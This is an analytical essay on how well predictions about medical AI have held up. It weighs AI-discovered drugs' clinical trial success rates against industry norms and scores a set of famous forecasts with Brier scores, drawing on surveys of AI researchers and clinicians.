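Demis Hassabis's prediction that Isomorphic would have drugs in trials by the end of 2025 was about starting a trial, so the relevant comparison is how long other AI companies took to start one, rather than these success rates. Recursion took about five years from its founding to get permission for its first trial, with a molecule it had licensed, while Exscientia and Insilico each took seven or eight years to start theirs. Isomorphic, founded in 2021, planned to do it in less than five. A forecaster in January 2025 who knew only this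 would have put the chance below half, though Hassabis also knew how far the company's projects had got, which could have justified a higher number.

Later evidence supports this. According to IntuitionLabs, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, found a median of 6.5 years from founding to phase 1 among 63 companies with AI drugs in trials. At that pace, Isomorphic would reach phase 1 in 2027 or 2028. The true median is probably longer, because the 63 don't include companies that never reached a trial.

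### Do AI drugs pass more often?

All of this assumes that AI drugs fail as often as others. Optimists can reply that AI produces better molecules, which should succeed more often, and there is some evidence of this in phase 1.

Jayatunga and colleagues made the first well-known count in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" companies, where AI had been central from the start, and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they defined AI-discovered drugs broadly, counting vaccines, old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and drugs against targets that AI had picked, as well as molecules found by AI. About half of the studies were in cancer. Most of the drugs were still in trials, so the success rates are based on far fewer than 75 drugs.

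| Phase | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | All drugs, 2011–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 29% |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result. In phase 1, the whole range lies above the industry's rate. A sceptic who had applied the industry's rate to those 24 drugs would have expected 12 or 13 to pass, far fewer than actually did.

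Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI drugs do better or worse than usual in phase 2. Four of the ten passed, but if AI drugs had exactly the usual 28.9% chance, four or more out of ten would still pass about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 40% from the usual 29%, researchers would need results from roughly 140 drugs. People have interpreted the 40% differently because they compared it with different norms. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, treats it as a return to the historical norm, while the investment data firm PitchBook treats it as better than the industry's 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

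#### Other explanations for the phase 1 result

The phase 1 difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it may not be due to better molecules. Part of it could come from different definitions of success. Exscientia's DSP-1181 had a favourable safety record in phase 1, and then Sumitomo dropped it. A researcher judging only safety would count that as a success, but Biomedtracker would count it as a failure because the drug didn't advance to phase 2. If five of the 21 successes were like this, the rate on Biomedtracker's definition would be 16 out of 24, or 67%, which is still high but much less striking. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results came from the companies' own announcements, and that companies use the label "AI-discovered" inconsistently.

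Phase 1 success rates also depend on how willing a company is to stop developing a drug. Chancellor reports that more than 75% of all drugs passed phase 1 in 2006–08 and fewer than 40% in 2021–23. The rate fell because companies started looking for early signs of benefit in phase 1 and stopping the drugs that showed none, not because drugs became much more dangerous. A small company with two drugs and impatient investors may be less willing to stop one than a large company with 50, and most AI companies are small.

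Roland's analysis answers this objection fairly well. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that sells data and trial services to drugmakers, compared AI drugs at small companies with other drugs at companies of similar size. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI drugs passed phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage over the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and phase 3 had too few results to analyse. Roland warns that the group of AI drugs was small because the institute included only drugs whose use of AI it had verified. This is the best evidence so far that the phase 1 advantage is real, though the advantage looks smaller than in the 2024 count.

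Comparing AI-discovered drugs with the usual odds does not rule out that AI companies pick easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programs work on well-known biology and on types of molecule that are less likely to cause safety problems. Those choices would explain a good phase 1 record even if the software contributed nothing. They would also make an average phase 2 record rather disappointing, since drugs based on well-known biology ought to do better than average there.

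#### How much the later studies add

Many later articles give the 80–90% figure for phase 1, but most of them repeat the 2024 count. PitchBook's analysis at the end of 2025 mentions ten completed trials and almost certainly uses the same data. Bilodeau links to two papers in Nature journals, one for the claim that AI drugs do better in phase 1 and the other for the warning that the advantage might not last. The second paper, Insilico's report in Nature Medicine on its own rentosertib trial, says that AI drugs have had "similar levels of phase 2 trial failure" to others, according to IntuitionLabs. That remark is candid for a paper about an AI company's leading drug, but it isn't based on a new count of trials.

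*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concluded in 2025 that AI compounds move through trials at rates similar to those of other drugs. This conclusion is consistent with Roland's figures for phase 2 but hard to reconcile with those for phase 1.

There is little new data. According to IntuitionLabs, Haque and colleagues counted 117 AI drugs that had entered trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. Jayatunga and colleagues had found ten that had completed phase 2 two years earlier, so the two teams must have included different drugs or defined completion differently. Another tracker lists more than 173 AI programs in trials. Any success rate for AI drugs therefore depends on which list a researcher uses.

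### The multiplication with better rates

The next table shows how the reported improvements would affect a drug's chance of approval. The two AI rows use the industry's 2011–20 rates for phase 3 and regulatory review because there aren't enough results from AI drugs to replace them.

| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Approved, of those entering phase 1 | Entrants needed for 100 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
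| All drugs, 2014–23 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 6.7% | 1,500 |
| All drugs, 2011–20 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 7.9% | 1,270 |
| AI improves phase 1 only (Roland) | 75% | 28.9% | 11.4% | 880 |
| AI improves phases 1 and 2 (Jayatunga and colleagues) | 87.5% | 40% | 18.3% | 550 |

The last row matches PitchBook's forecast that the overall chance of success may rise from about 8% to 18% "should these early results persist as we expect". The forecast can't be scored because it has no deadline and is worded with "may". It also depends heavily on ten drugs. If both rates were at the bottom of their confidence intervals, the overall chance would be about 4%, worse than the industry's, and if both were at the top, it would be about 38%.

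PitchBook called the advances behind these numbers "nothing short of revolutionary". Boston Consulting Group, whose analysts produced the 2024 count, judged the net effect positive but modest, according to ProMarket. Both descriptions are defensible. Doubling the success rate would be very valuable to the industry, but the promise of 100 drugs would still have failed, because even at the doubled rate it would have required about 550 drugs in trials.

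The few phase 3 results so far are no more decisive. Zasocitinib succeeded, but a schizophrenia drug from Sumitomo failed. MedCity News (2023) describes the Sumitomo drug as AI-discovered, and the company attributed its failure to unusually large improvements among patients on placebo. One success out of two drugs is consistent with the usual success rate of 58%, but also with nearly any other rate.

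### Is biology the bottleneck?

Even a perfect record in phase 1 would raise the overall chance of approval only to about 15%, because most of the drugs would still fail later. This is the sceptics' main argument. One Nucleus' *AI drug discovery lie* quotes Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist and industry blogger, who argues that AI needs "much, much more knowledge of human biology". The computational scientist Peter Coveney makes a related point in Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*. On this view, slow searches for molecules were never the main reason that so few drugs reach patients. Scannell explains Eroom's Law in a similar way.

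Records of why drugs fail mostly support them. *Sources & Evidence*, a page of references from the newsletter Deep Phenotype, cites a 2011 analysis by Arrowsmith of late-stage trial failures. Of the drugs that failed in phase 3 between 2007 and 2010, 66% failed because they did not work well enough and 21% because they were not safe enough. In phase 2, 51% of failures were because the drug did not work well enough.

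Combining these shares with the success rates shows how much each kind of failure matters. If software could eliminate every safety failure in phase 3, the pass rate there would rise from 58% to about 67%. Eliminating every failure for lack of benefit would instead raise it to about 86%. If drugs also stopped failing phase 2 for lack of benefit, the overall chance of approval from phase 1 would be about 26%, compared with 15% if every drug passed phase 1. The calculation is crude, since a drug that avoids one kind of failure may fail for another reason, but the difference is large.

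However, a drug can fail to work even when it has the right target. The body may have broken the molecule down so quickly that the dose was too low, which is a problem of chemistry, or the trial may have enrolled patients with the wrong form of the disease. When AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010, it found recurring problems with the evidence for the target, the amount of drug that reached it, and the choice of patients. The sceptics are right about which failures matter most, but better chemistry could prevent some of them.

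The sceptics also have a strong case on speed. Insilico takes 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, according to the survey that BioSpace cites. That saves a year or two but doesn't change how many drugs fail. Faster and cheaper discovery would let a company try more drugs, as PitchBook points out, and more attempts at the same odds would produce more approvals. But each drug still needs trials, which cost far more than discovery. Across the industry, Roland found that success rates had not changed from the year before and that development had become slower.

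### Choosing targets and patients

Optimists have a good answer to the argument about biology, which is that AI can also help researchers choose better targets and work out which patients a drug is most likely to help. Some of Lowe's readers adopted the slogan that AI will matter when it reduces failures due to "target choice or toxicology". Century of Bio's *Machine brains and their discontents* replies that machine learning is already a powerful way to model biology's complexity.

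There is decent evidence that better choices of this kind raise success rates, whether people or AI make them. After AstraZeneca imposed stricter rules on targets, doses and patients, the share of its drug candidates that got through phase 3 rose from 4% to 19%. The company also cut its number of projects, so the rules may not explain the whole increase. BIO's 2016 study found that drugs succeeded more often in every phase when developers used a biological marker, such as a tumour mutation, to select patients. Diseases with such markers are often better understood, which would explain part of the difference.

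The success rates above hardly test whether AI makes these choices better than people do. According to Roland, the largest group of AI programs in IQVIA's analysis used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that was already known. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful did both. If AI improved molecules but not the choice of target, one would expect this mixture of programs to have an ordinary phase 2 success rate. That rate is therefore little evidence of how well AI chose targets in the minority of programs where it did so.

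Of the five best-known programs in that minority, BenevolentAI's eczema drug, Verge's ALS drug and Recursion's REC-994 have stopped, rentosertib has reached phase 3, and REC-4881 is undecided. Recursion used its software to identify REC-4881, a drug licensed from Takeda, as a possible treatment for an inherited disease that fills the bowel with growths that can turn cancerous. In an early trial the growths shrank by a median of 43% in three months, according to PharmaVoice, and the trial should finish in 2027. One advance out of four decided cases is close to the usual phase 2 rate, but four is far too few to judge by, and these are the cases that journalists wrote about.

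More computing power alone may not improve the record, because AI can only find targets through the data it learns from. The optimists are right if those data contain enough clues about what causes a disease for a better model to find some that people overlooked. But no model can recover crucial facts about the human body that are missing from the data, and where that is the problem, Lowe is right until somebody does the experiments. The answer probably differs between diseases. The drug company Scripta Therapeutics wrote in European Biotechnology that it sees no evidence yet that companies relying heavily on AI come up with more novel biology, and complained that many companies still chase the same fashionable targets.

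Counting phase 2 results separately for drugs whose targets AI chose and drugs whose molecules it designed could settle the dispute. That will take years, because only eight to ten AI programs of any kind have completed phase 2, and about 140 are needed to detect even a fairly large improvement. Until then, forecasters have good reason to give an AI drug better odds than usual in phase 1, but not in phase 2.

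## Computing scores from a small set of predictions

A verdict of "failed" or "came true" is enough to calculate a hit rate, but a Brier score also requires the forecaster's probability. Frey and Osborne put the risk of automation for physicians and surgeons at under 1%. Almost nobody else who made predictions about medical AI gave a number, so the scorer has to infer a probability from the wording.

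### Turning words into probabilities

*CAPphrase* (Kucharski) reports the results of an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people assigned a number to each of 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the figures below from those answers.

| Phrase | Median answer | Range of the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Will happen | 100% | 91–100% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
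| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |

People largely agree on what the strongest phrases mean but disagree about the weaker ones. Official definitions don't always help. According to Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, British intelligence reports use "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40–50%, but the typical reader takes it to mean 60%. The quiz takers were mostly well-educated native English speakers, and they saw each phrase without context.

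The rule below follows the quiz where it can.

| Wording | Assigned probability |
|---|---|
| The forecaster gave a number | That number |
| "Completely obvious", or "highly unlikely" for something that the forecaster says won't happen | 95% |
| "Will", or a flat statement with no hedge | 90% |
| "Likely", "reasonable to expect" | 75% |
| "Hopefully", "our goal", "that's the plan" | 70% |
| "Could", "might", "potentially" | No score |

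"Will" gets 90% instead of the quiz's 100% because people often leave out their doubts when they speak, and few would bet everything they own on a forecast about medicine. The quiz had no phrase like "that's the plan". A company that announces a plan presumably thinks it will probably succeed, but everyone knows that plans slip, so 70% seems about right for that phrase, though someone else could defend 60% or 80%. If reports of the wording differ, the scorer uses the milder version.

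Hindsight is a bigger danger. Someone who already knows that a prediction failed may remember its wording as more or less confident, depending on whom they want to blame. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) presents a good protection against this. Several readers estimate the probability that a text conveys, ignoring their own beliefs, and the scorer averages their estimates. Other people then research what happened without seeing the forecast.

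Lehner and colleagues tried the method on 237 political forecasts from 14 documents. The readers' estimates were fairly consistent, though one reader's averaged 71% and another's 62%. When two people both gave a definite verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. The method would be hard to use for famous predictions about medical AI, because most suitable readers already know that hospitals still employ radiologists. A fixed rule is cruder, but it gives the same words the same number whether or not the prediction came true.

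There is some evidence that converting probability words into numbers can work. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and found that 2,013 had wording they could convert. Those 2,013 forecasts were very well calibrated. The result may not apply to executives' predictions, because executives may choose such words to impress investors, while intelligence analysts choose them to inform a government.

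Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, argues that an objective measure such as the Brier score is inappropriate for loosely worded predictions. Spicer gives two points to a prediction that was clearly right, one to a near miss or an ambiguous case, and none to one that was clearly wrong. This method doesn't require inventing probabilities, but it can't detect overconfidence, because a clearly wrong prediction scores zero whether the forecaster was 95% or 60% sure.

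### What ten predictions can show

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 90% and three come true. Each success scores 0.01 and each failure 0.81.

$$\frac{3 \times 0.01 + 7 \times 0.81}{10} = 0.57$$

Someone who said 30% every time would have scored (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. That comparison is slightly unfair, since only a person who knew the results would pick exactly 30%. But saying 20% or 40% every time would have scored 0.22, so someone with a rough idea of the base rate could have done almost as well.

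A forecaster who made ten predictions with 90% confidence and got three right has a hit rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The forecaster was clearly overconfident. If predictions made with 90% confidence came true 90% of the time, three or fewer successes would happen about once in 100,000 sets of ten. Ten predictions don't show much else, because the forecaster's usual hit rate could be 10% or 60%, and another forecaster who got five out of ten might be no better.

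Ranking forecasters takes far more data. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate skill from luck. Even that may be too few. In a simulation in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, one forecaster was considerably better than the other, but 100 questions were enough to show a statistically significant difference less than half the time. These figures also assume that the questions are unrelated, but predictions about one company's drugs are related.

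### How AI researchers' forecasts scored

A survey of AI researchers gives a larger example, with real probabilities. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers about when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing simple computer programs. For each milestone, researchers gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it was feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

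Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Nobody can observe what a laboratory could do if it tried, so he counted a milestone only if somebody had publicly achieved it. He allowed a year for the work, so he used the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. By his count, 10 milestones had been achieved, though he thought any count from 7 to 15 was defensible. The criterion is strict on the researchers. For instance, AI had not beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, but possibly only because no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

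He then rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had given. If they gave a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, he recorded 10%. The resulting Brier score was 0.21.

To test whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic about dates, Levermore multiplied the number of years in each prediction by the same factor and scored the predictions again. A factor of 1.5, for example, turns a prediction of six years into one of nine.

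| Dates used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both) |
| Shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

The original dates scored best, so the researchers as a group were neither much too early nor much too late. The shuffled dates scored worst, which suggests that the researchers also had some idea which milestones would come first, although Levermore shuffled the dates only once.

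However, ten of the 32 milestones happened, and someone who gave each of them a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. The researchers did well to expect about nine successes in total, but on this measure, their views about the order in which milestones would happen helped no more than knowing the overall rate. Most of their penalty came from six milestones that happened even though Levermore had recorded their chance as 10%, including writing simple Python code and transcribing speech as well as a typical person.

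#### The later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the researchers surveyed predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though it had already reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years. Most respondents in 2022 were new, but AI Impacts had chosen them in nearly the same way, so the good result in 2016 may have been partly luck.

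Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. In 2022, their expected date for the typical milestone was three years later than it had been in 2016. People who always say "in about six years" will look accurate if they happen to say it six years before the event.

The wording of the question also changed the answers. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for its chance within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but to be able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks,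 so the two dates should be close. The 2023 researchers also gave a later date for automating surgeons than researchers had in 2016. Grace and colleagues, who ran the surveys, see signs that the researchers are not accurate forecasters across these questions.

Newer forecasting exercises have had mixed results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks (the standard tests of AI systems) but too low on revenue. In the same survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Another group of experts was much too cautious about one programming test. Their median forecast of the best score in 2026 was 14%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters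 Think About the Future of AI Research*, but an OpenAI model reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

### Thirteen predictions about medical AI

The next table applies the wording rule to every prediction in the earlier sections that has a deadline, wording the rule can convert, and a verdict of true or failed. This excludes some well-known predictions. Accenture and Andrew Hopkins said "potentially", which the rule can't convert. Gartner's claim about new drugs can't be judged true or failed when read loosely, and IBM's promise of 2013 is known only from a journalist's impression.

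| Predictor and prediction | Year | Deadline | Kind of claim | Assigned probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz: computers routinely advise doctors | 1970 | 2000 | Adoption | 90% | Failed |
| Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits: no very helpful programs until about 2000 | 1987 | Shortly before 2000 | Capability | 95% | Came true |
| WellPoint and IBM: Watson at several cancer centres | 2011 | Early 2012 | Adoption | 70% | Failed |
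| Frey and Osborne: computers don't take over doctors' work | 2013 | 2023 | Employment | 99% | Came true |
| Obermeyer and Emanuel: algorithms that forecast how patients will fare are in use | 2016 | 2021 | Adoption | 90% | Came true |
| Hinton: software reads images better than radiologists | 2016 | October 2026 | Capability | 95% | Failed |
| Hinton: fewer radiologists | 2016 | October 2026 | Employment | 90% | Failed |
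| IBM: Watson covers 12 types of cancer | 2017 | End of 2017 | Capability | 90% | Probably came true |
| Gibson: 100 treatments from Recursion | About 2017 | End of 2025 | Approval | 70% | Failed |
| Topol Review: all NHS trusts highly digital | 2019 | End of 2023 | Adoption | 75% | Failed |
| Topol Review: telemedicine in routine use | 2019 | February 2029 | Adoption | 90% | Came true |
| Hassabis: Isomorphic's drugs in trials | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Approval | 70% | Failed |
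| Takeda: application to sell zasocitinib | December 2025 | March 2027 | Approval | 70% | Came true |

The squared gaps add up to 4.68, and dividing by 13 gives a Brier score of 0.36. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The assigned probabilities average 84%, but only six of the 13 predictions (46%) came true. If the probabilities had been well calibrated, the expected score would have been about 0.12.

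Five of the eight predictions given a probability of 90% or more came true, compared with one of the five given 70% or 75%. The lower-probability group consists mostly of companies' plans and goals, so 70% may be too high a probability to infer from a stated plan. The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a record for political experts similar to that of the higher group. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that when they were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

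The score applies only to these 13 predictions, not to forecasters in general, because the predictions are not a random sample. They also come from only nine people or organizations, counting the two involving Schwartz as one source and the two involving IBM as another.

#### Changing the assumptions

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) tested how much its scoring decisions mattered. The 1,514 forecasts by intelligence analysts had a Brier score of 0.074. Adding forecasts with unclear outcomes, counted as a quarter, half or three-quarters true, raised the score to 0.090. Instead adding forecasts that said only "could" or "might", each treated as 50%, raised it to 0.097. Neither decision changed the paper's conclusion that the analysts were good forecasters.

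The same kind of check changes the medical score far more.

| Version | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 6 of 13 | 0.36 |
| Milder probabilities | 6 of 13 | 0.27 |
| Looser verdicts | 7 of 12 | 0.27 |
| Milder probabilities and looser verdicts | 7 of 12 | 0.22 |
| Stricter verdicts | 5 of 14 | 0.45 |
| Only deadlines that have passed | 4 of 11 | 0.42 |

The milder version moves every inferred probability halfway towards 50%, so 90% becomes 70%. Frey and Osborne's number stays the same because they stated it themselves. The looser verdicts count Hinton's capability claim as true, on the grounds that abdominal CT is broad enough, and leave out the NHS target as a wish rather than a prediction. The stricter verdicts count Gartner's prediction as failed, along with Obermeyer and Emanuel's forecast that software would displace much of radiologists' work in "years, not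 decades". They also leave out IBM's prediction about 12 types of cancer, because the evidence doesn't show that the company met its deadline.

The last row corrects a bias in favour of optimists. A prediction that something will happen by 2029 can come true in 2020 but can't fail until 2029, so anyone who scores it early will find successes before failures. The predictions about telemedicine and Takeda's application are both in the table because they came true before their deadlines.

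Predictors look worse than a coin toss in every version except the one that is generous in two ways, but the evidence of overconfidence is weaker than that suggests. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 13 is 19% to 75%, which excludes the average assigned probability of 84% but includes the milder average of 69%. Someone who thinks "will" means 70% could reasonably say that 13 predictions are too few to show overconfidence.

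A single verdict can also change the score a lot. Changing only Hinton's capability claim from failed to true lowers the score from 0.36 to 0.29. Under Spicer's points system, Hinton's claim gets one point as a near miss, as do IBM's prediction about 12 cancers and Obermeyer and Emanuel's about patient forecasts. The total is 11 points out of 26, or 42%, close to the simple hit rate.

### Late or wrong

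Hinton and Gibson both defended failed predictions by saying they had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Political experts do the same. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book on them lists "off on timing" among their defences of bad forecasts. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, had already found that experts were attracted to the idea that a predicted event had nearly happened when that idea protected their forecasts from refutation.

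The defence is sometimes true, and Levermore's date-shifting test can help check it. He shifted a whole set of forecasts to look for a shared bias, but the scorer can also shift one failed prediction at a time to see whether it would have succeeded given 1.5 times as long. The scorer should set the factor in advance, because with enough extra time almost any prediction of progress can count as merely late.

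| Failed prediction | Time allowed | Deadline with 1.5 times as long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, computer advice | 30 years | 2015 | Late, if automatic warnings about drug interactions count |
| WellPoint and IBM, Watson at cancer centres | About 6 months | Mid-2012 | Still failed |
| Hinton, better than radiologists | 10 years | October 2031 | Open, looks late |
| Hinton, fewer radiologists | 10 years | October 2031 | Open, looks wrong |
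| Gibson, 100 treatments | About 8 years | About 2029 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Topol Review, digital NHS trusts | Nearly 5 years | Mid-2026 | Unclear |
| Hassabis, drugs in trials | 11 months | June 2026 | Still failed |

The test clearly distinguishes Hinton's claim about capability from his claim about employment. Software has moved steadily towards the capability he predicted, and the shifted deadline of 2031 happens to match his own later estimate. The number of US radiologists has moved in the opposite direction from his prediction for ten years, so the extra time has not brought that prediction closer to coming true so far.

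Gibson's defence fails because his main error was the number of drugs he predicted. Recursion had eight drugs in trials about 12 years after its founding. At that rate, it would take about 150 years to reach 100 drugs, even if it never dropped one.

WellPoint and IBM were late by a larger factor than the test allows. They announced their first commercial products about 17 months after the prediction, nearly three times as long as they had given themselves. Isomorphic has already taken almost twice as long as Hassabis said it would and still hasn't started a trial. That could still turn out to be an ordinary delay, because a short deadline is easy to miss by a large factor. A six-month delay doubles the time taken if the forecast was six months, but adds only 5% if it was ten years.

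The same extra time should apply to sceptics' predictions, although it makes them harder to get right. Frey and Osborne's prediction was correct over ten years, but allowing 1.5 times as long would leave it unresolved until 2028.

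## Which predictors and which kinds of claim proved reliable

The 13 scored predictions divide by kind of claim as follows.

| Kind of claim | Came true | Failed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Approval | 1 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Adoption | 2 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Employment | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | None |

Two of the three capability claims came true, compared with three of the seven claims about adoption, employment or outcomes, but this difference could easily be chance. If the five successes were assigned at random among the ten predictions, capability claims would get at least two of them half the time. Capability claims might still be expected to do better, because they only require the software to work, while the others also depend on hospitals, insurers and patients.

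The two capability predictions that came true were also easy to get right. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits said that very helpful programs were unlikely before about 2000, and IBM said that its own product would cover five more cancers by December. Hinton made the only bold capability claim, and it narrowly failed. Even if it were counted as true, three correct predictions out of three would happen by chance about one time in six.

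Some claims about adoption and employment scored well, including those by the Topol Review on telemedicine, Obermeyer and Emanuel on patient forecasts, and Frey and Osborne on doctors' work. No claim about outcomes could be scored, because each forecaster either gave no deadline, said "potentially", or chose a date that hasn't arrived.

### Test scores and real effects

Larger forecasting studies suggest a clearer pattern, in which people underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will achieve outside them. The best evidence comes from two studies about laboratory biology.

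*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, contains predictions by 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) of when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most predicted it would happen after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025.

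That summer the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks such as growing human cells. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 77 forecasters. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. Only four or five people in each group completed the tasks, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but the forecasters had expected a large one.

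A bigger tournament had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions in 2022, 38 of which have now been resolved. On four tests of AI, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. Both groups were much too optimistic about technology that somebody has to build and pay for. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

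The British GPs who doubted in 2018 that software would ever diagnose as well as they did also underestimated what it could do. Hinton overestimated it, so the pattern has exceptions.

### Who made the predictions

| Predictor | Came true | Failed | Examples without a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 0 | 2 | None |
| Companies and their founders | 2 | 3 | Hopkins on all new drugs |
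| Investors and consultancies | 0 | 0 | Khosla's 80%, Accenture's $150 billion, Gartner's 30% |
| Clinicians | 2 | 1 | Dreyer and Langlotz on radiologists |
| Governments and their reviews | 1 | 1 | The UK's 22,000 cancer deaths |
| Other academics | 1 | 0 | Gans on medical imaging |

The AI researchers' record is one remark by one man. If Hassabis also counts as an AI researcher, their record is none correct out of three. Schwartz made two of the three predictions by clinicians, one of them with two computer scientists. Investors and consultancies have no record because they worded their best-known forecasts too loosely to score.

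Whether the companies' predictions came true depended partly on how much work remained. Takeda already had its trial results when it said it would apply for approval, and IBM was extending a product it already sold. Gibson and Hassabis, the two founders, were predicting the results of research their companies hadn't finished. WellPoint and IBM also missed a date in 2011, when their medical product did not yet exist.

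In the table, both predictions that something would not happen came true, compared with four of the 11 that something would. Accuracy varied less with the predictor's job.

### How well doctors predict clinical trials

Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University and his colleagues have asked medical experts for probabilities and then waited for the results. Their studies cover treatments in general rather than AI, but unlike the set of 13 predictions, they did not depend on inferring numbers from words or choosing famous remarks.

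*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials by email, and 740 replied with forecasts for their own trial.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment succeeds on the trial's main measure | 60% | 43% of 104 trials | 0.25 |
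| The trial recruits all its patients | 79% | 43% of 281 trials | 0.38 |
| The trial closes on time | 72% | 13% of 536 trials | 0.52 |

The investigators had some insight into the science. Given one trial that succeeded and one that didn't, they had assigned the higher probability to the successful one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For predicting whether a trial would close on time, the figure was only 55%. Someone who knew only that 27% of such trials close on time would have scored 0.14 on that question, compared with the investigators' 0.52.

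Only a sixth of the investigators replied, and the trials in the sample may have been slower than usual, since 13% finished on time, compared with 27% of trials generally. Even so, the investigators' forecast of 72% was far too high. They were worst at predicting dates, and predictions about AI drugs have mostly been about dates.

Experts judging other people's trials were less optimistic but not always more accurate. Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to forecast five trials each in their own subspecialty (*Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*). The specialists gave the trials a 34% chance of success on average, and 40% succeeded, so as a group they were slightly too pessimistic. But they could hardly tell the successes from the failures, and their Brier score of 0.29 was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%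 every time.

Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, found better forecasts among 148 specialists in breast and blood cancers, who predicted the results of 25 trials. The specialists scored about 0.22 and ranked a successful trial above an unsuccessful one at least 70% of the time. Half had first practised on five finished trials and learned how they did, but this made no measurable difference. The two studies' results may differ simply because each used few trials, and a couple of surprising results can badly worsen every forecaster's score.

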